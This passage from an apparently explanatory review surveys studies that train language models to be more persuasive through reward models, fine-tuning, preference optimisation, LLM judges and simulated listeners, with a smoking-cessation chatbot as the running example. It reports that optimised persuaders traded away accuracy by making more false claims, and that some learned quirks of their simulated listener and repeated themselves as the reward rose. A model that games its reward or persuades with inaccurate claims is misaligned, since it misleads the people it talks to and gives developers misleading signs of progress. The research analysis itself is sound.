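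Hackenburg and colleagues then tested the reward model on new participants. At each turn of a conversation, the chatbot wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study) and sent the one with the highest predicted change. The researchers compared participants' agreement afterwards with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also tried fine-tuning two open Llama 3.1 models on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations.

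| Models | Method | Gain in persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small and large versions | Reward model, best of 12 | +2.32 |
| Llama 3.1, small and large versions | Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | Reward model, best of 12 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | Reward model, best of 20 | +0.80 |
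| Companies' models, both studies combined | Reward model | +0.63 |

In the version of the study that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science*, the Llama models started from an effect of 7.3 points and the companies' models from 9.8. The reward model therefore made the Llama models about 32 per cent more persuasive and the companies' models about 6 per cent. The small Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which is at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

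The formula gives a gain of 32 per cent from 12 candidates if ρ is about 0.5 and τ is 40 per cent. This is only a rough reading of the experiment, because the chatbot chose a reply at every turn, while the researchers measured the effect of the whole conversation. The experiment also can't separate ρ from τ, since a good reward model choosing among similar replies can produce the same gain as a poor one choosing among varied replies.

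For the companies' models, similar replies are the likelier explanation. The reward model was trained on GPT-4o's own conversations, so it should score GPT-4o's replies at least as accurately as Llama's. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from. They consider their gains a lower bound because the candidates at each turn all followed the same persuasion strategy, and choosing across strategies would have offered more variety.

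Differences in how ready participants were to change their minds could have distorted what this reward model learned, as they can distort a study of ratings. The conversations include what participants wrote, and someone who writes "I suppose that's fair" is probably about to report a change of mind. A reward model can therefore predict change well by identifying persuadable people, but this doesn't help it choose between 12 candidate replies to the same person. Its predictive accuracy would be a poor measure of its usefulness, but the randomised test on new participants shows that it also learned something about replies.

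The same problem may explain why imitation had so little effect. The most persuasive conversations rank highest partly because their participants were easier to persuade. If replies account for 1 per cent of the variance in belief change, then on the same assumption about τ, the replies in the top tenth of conversations are on average only about 7 per cent more effective than usual.

### Preference optimisation on people's changed answers

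In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested fine-tuning and then preference optimisation on a small Llama model that they had first trained on conspiracy websites. They randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Each person read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state, and reported their agreement before and after each text.

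| What participants read | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Texts by the conspiracy-trained model | 0.103 |
| Texts by the same model after fine-tuning on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Texts by the fine-tuned model after preference optimisation | 0.185 |
| Texts by GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning raised attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 (*d* = 0.30). Preference optimisation raised it only a little further, to 0.185 (*d* = 0.03), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

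Dalmiere and colleagues trained on measured changes in people's answers, not on persuasiveness judgments, so their result isn't evidence that training on such judgments doesn't work. They built their pairs from the before-and-after answers in Anthropic's 2024 persuasion test. For each pair, they took two arguments for the same claim and marked the one followed by the larger change as the winner. They kept only pairs in which the two changes differed by more than two points. Hackenburg and colleagues had success with the same kind of label.

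It was probably a very noisy version of that label. Each record seems to hold one reader's answers, so an argument may have won because its reader was easier to persuade. If arguments account for 1 per cent of the variance in how much people change their minds, the better of two arguments would show the larger change only about 53 per cent of the time. Keeping only pairs with a wide gap between the two changes helps, but even when the gap is twice the standard deviation of all the gaps, the winner would be the better argument only about 58 per cent of the time.

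Dalmiere and colleagues add that the pairs came from the same data as the fine-tuning, so the model may already have learned most of what it could from them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this explanation, reporting that the gains from preference optimisation depend mostly on the quality of the preferred outputs and much less on that of the rejected ones. In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, the preferred arguments came from a pool that the model had already learned to imitate.

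The study is also too small to rule out a useful gain from preference optimisation. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the last two training stages runs from about −0.05 to 0.06. Fine-tuning had taken the model 0.12 above the neutral text, so preference optimisation could have added up to half that amount. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that their result doesn't establish that the two stages are equivalent, and that they didn't preregister the study.

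Some of their other results are odd. GPT-4 was no more persuasive than the neutral text, although its texts were personalised and other experiments have found models of that generation persuasive. In a supplementary analysis that accounts for people's starting attitudes, the preference-optimised model is 0.12 below the fine-tuned one at the median starting attitude, which is hard to reconcile with nearly equal averages in randomly assigned groups. The fine-tuning result is more reliable, but the fine-tuned model was compared with one trained on conspiracy websites, so part of the gain may come from learning to write an ordinary argument about the question.

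### Language models as judges

Human labels are expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. These models are fairly good at predicting which argument people will call more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model agreed with the majority of human judges on 72 per cent of pairs, while two individual people agreed with each other on 56 per cent. That comparison slightly favours the model, because a majority's judgements are more consistent than one person's.

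Predicting which argument will change someone's mind seems to be much harder. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. They left out deltas that came after further exchanges, so the winning reply had changed the poster's view by itself. They then told eight language models to play the poster and decide separately whether each reply would change the poster's view.

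Agreement with the real posters ranged from a Cohen's κ of 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because exactly half the replies had earned a delta, accuracy is (1 + κ)/2, or 54 to 59 per cent. Using a model's verdicts to pick the winner of each pair, with a coin toss when both replies got the same verdict, would be right equally often. This accuracy is close to how often the higher-rated of two messages has the larger effect.

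A score of 54 to 59 per cent corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.12 to 0.28 by the sign formula. Choosing the best of 12 replies with such a judge would gain about 8 to 18 per cent, if τ is again 40 per cent of the average effect. The judges may be somewhat better than this, because a delta records only one person's decision. The poster may never have read the losing reply, and another reader might have preferred it. Even a perfect judge of how persuasive replies are in general would therefore get some pairs wrong.

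Some of the errors were systematic. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and the models. But people were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Confident language made replies more persuasive to people but had no detectable effect on the models' judgments. The models also gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A chatbot trained on these judgments would learn to repeat the smoker's own words, even though a new argument would be more likely to persuade her.

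The models also differed in how readily they predicted that a reply would change the poster's view. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted a change for about 80 per cent of all replies, including three-quarters of those that hadn't changed it. GLM-4.7 predicted a change for only about a third of all replies. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge as outside observers instead of playing the poster, all eight predicted fewer changes of view. A chatbot's reward would therefore depend partly on which model the developer picked as the judge and how they worded its instructions.

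### Training against a simulated listener

Several researchers have moved from judging finished texts to training persuaders in conversation with a language model that plays the listener. This can produce any number of labelled conversations without recruiting participants. Han, Liu and You (2026) did this with small models in *ToMAP*. After each exchange, they asked the simulated listener how far it agreed with the claim and with its opposite, since language models sometimes agree with both. They rewarded the persuader according to the change in a score that balanced the two answers.

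They tested the trained persuaders on Qwen2.5, the listener used in training, and on two models not used in training. The table shows the average shift in agreement over three sets of topics, in percentage points. The trained persuaders in the table were trained with reinforcement learning alone.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5 (used in training) | Llama 3.1 | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
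| Qwen, after training | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama, before training | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama, after training | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |

The Llama persuader improved against all three listeners. The Qwen persuader improved against two but became about a quarter less effective against Phi-4, so part of what it learned was specific to its training partner. Han and colleagues' full method adds a step in which the persuader anticipates the listener's objections and estimates how firmly the listener holds them. With this step, the Qwen persuader scored 22.0 against Phi-4, about the same as before any training.

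These tests used a simulated listener instead of a person. To check it, the researchers sampled 100 conversations and asked human experts to infer from the text what the listener now thought. The experts agreed closely with the listener's own answers (κ = 0.725), which shows that its replies matched its reported attitude. This agreement doesn't show that a person would have reacted the same way. Chen and colleagues tested that question and found κ below 0.18.

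Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a similar label. Their listener chose one of seven stances after hearing the persuader, and the persuader's reward rose as that stance moved closer to its goal. Training made a small Llama model much more effective, and the improvement carried over to other simulated listeners. Forty-five people read 149 transcripts and judged whether the listener's changes of mind were reasonable, but again nobody measured whether the readers changed their own minds. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) adds a reward based on the listener's beliefs during the conversation, and compares it with a reward that includes a judge model's score for the persuader's strategy. Its test set is 120 scripted scenarios.

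Success with unfamiliar simulated listeners is weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues found that language models agree with one another considerably more than with people. A persuader that learned to exploit a preference common to language models would do well with every simulated listener but be no better at persuading smokers. Cheng and You themselves cite an earlier finding by Anthropic researchers that a language model's persuasiveness scores matched human results poorly.

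Simulated listeners are still useful for the agency's early work, such as discarding replies that ignore the smoker's question. To find out whether the training had worked, the agency would have to randomly assign real smokers to the version of the chatbot from before the training or the version from after it. Detecting a difference of *d* = 0.1 between the two would take about 1,600 smokers per version.

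### Better scores without better replies

Under the best-of-n formula, the winning reply of 12 has a label 1.63 standard deviations above average whatever ρ is. With a ρ of 0.25, its true effect is only 0.41 standard deviations above average. A developer who tracks only ratings would see the same improvement whether the ratings matched real effects perfectly or hardly at all. Companies have trained chatbots on human preferences for several years, and the same arithmetic applies to any quality that people judge imperfectly, such as accuracy.

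Selection also increases any other trait that correlates with a high label. For example, when Han and colleagues trained persuaders by reinforcement learning alone, the persuaders repeated themselves more as the reward rose, until up to 12 per cent of the eight-word sequences in one turn also appeared in the next. In longer conversations, the Qwen persuader's advantage stopped growing after the first few turns, then its results declined.

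The evidence from human participants concerns accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model with the Llama models, persuasion rose by 2.32 points and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. The reward model had learned only from changes in belief, so a false claim that came with a large change counted as a success. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained the two versions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether training for approval was the cause.

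These results come from training on belief change. Training on people's approval could have the same side effect, perhaps a larger one, because someone comparing two replies for a few seconds can't look up the figures in them. A reply with an invented statistic would then be rated as highly as one with a real statistic, and higher than one that admits uncertainty. The persuasion experiments haven't tested this prediction, which is based on how people produce the labels.

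The models don't seem to have persuaded people by making false claims. The reward model made the Llama models produce about one more factual claim per conversation, and conversations with more claims were more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all their conditions, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive once they controlled for the total number of claims. A developer could therefore score replies for accuracy as well as predicted change in opinion, and might lose little persuasiveness by rejecting the false ones.
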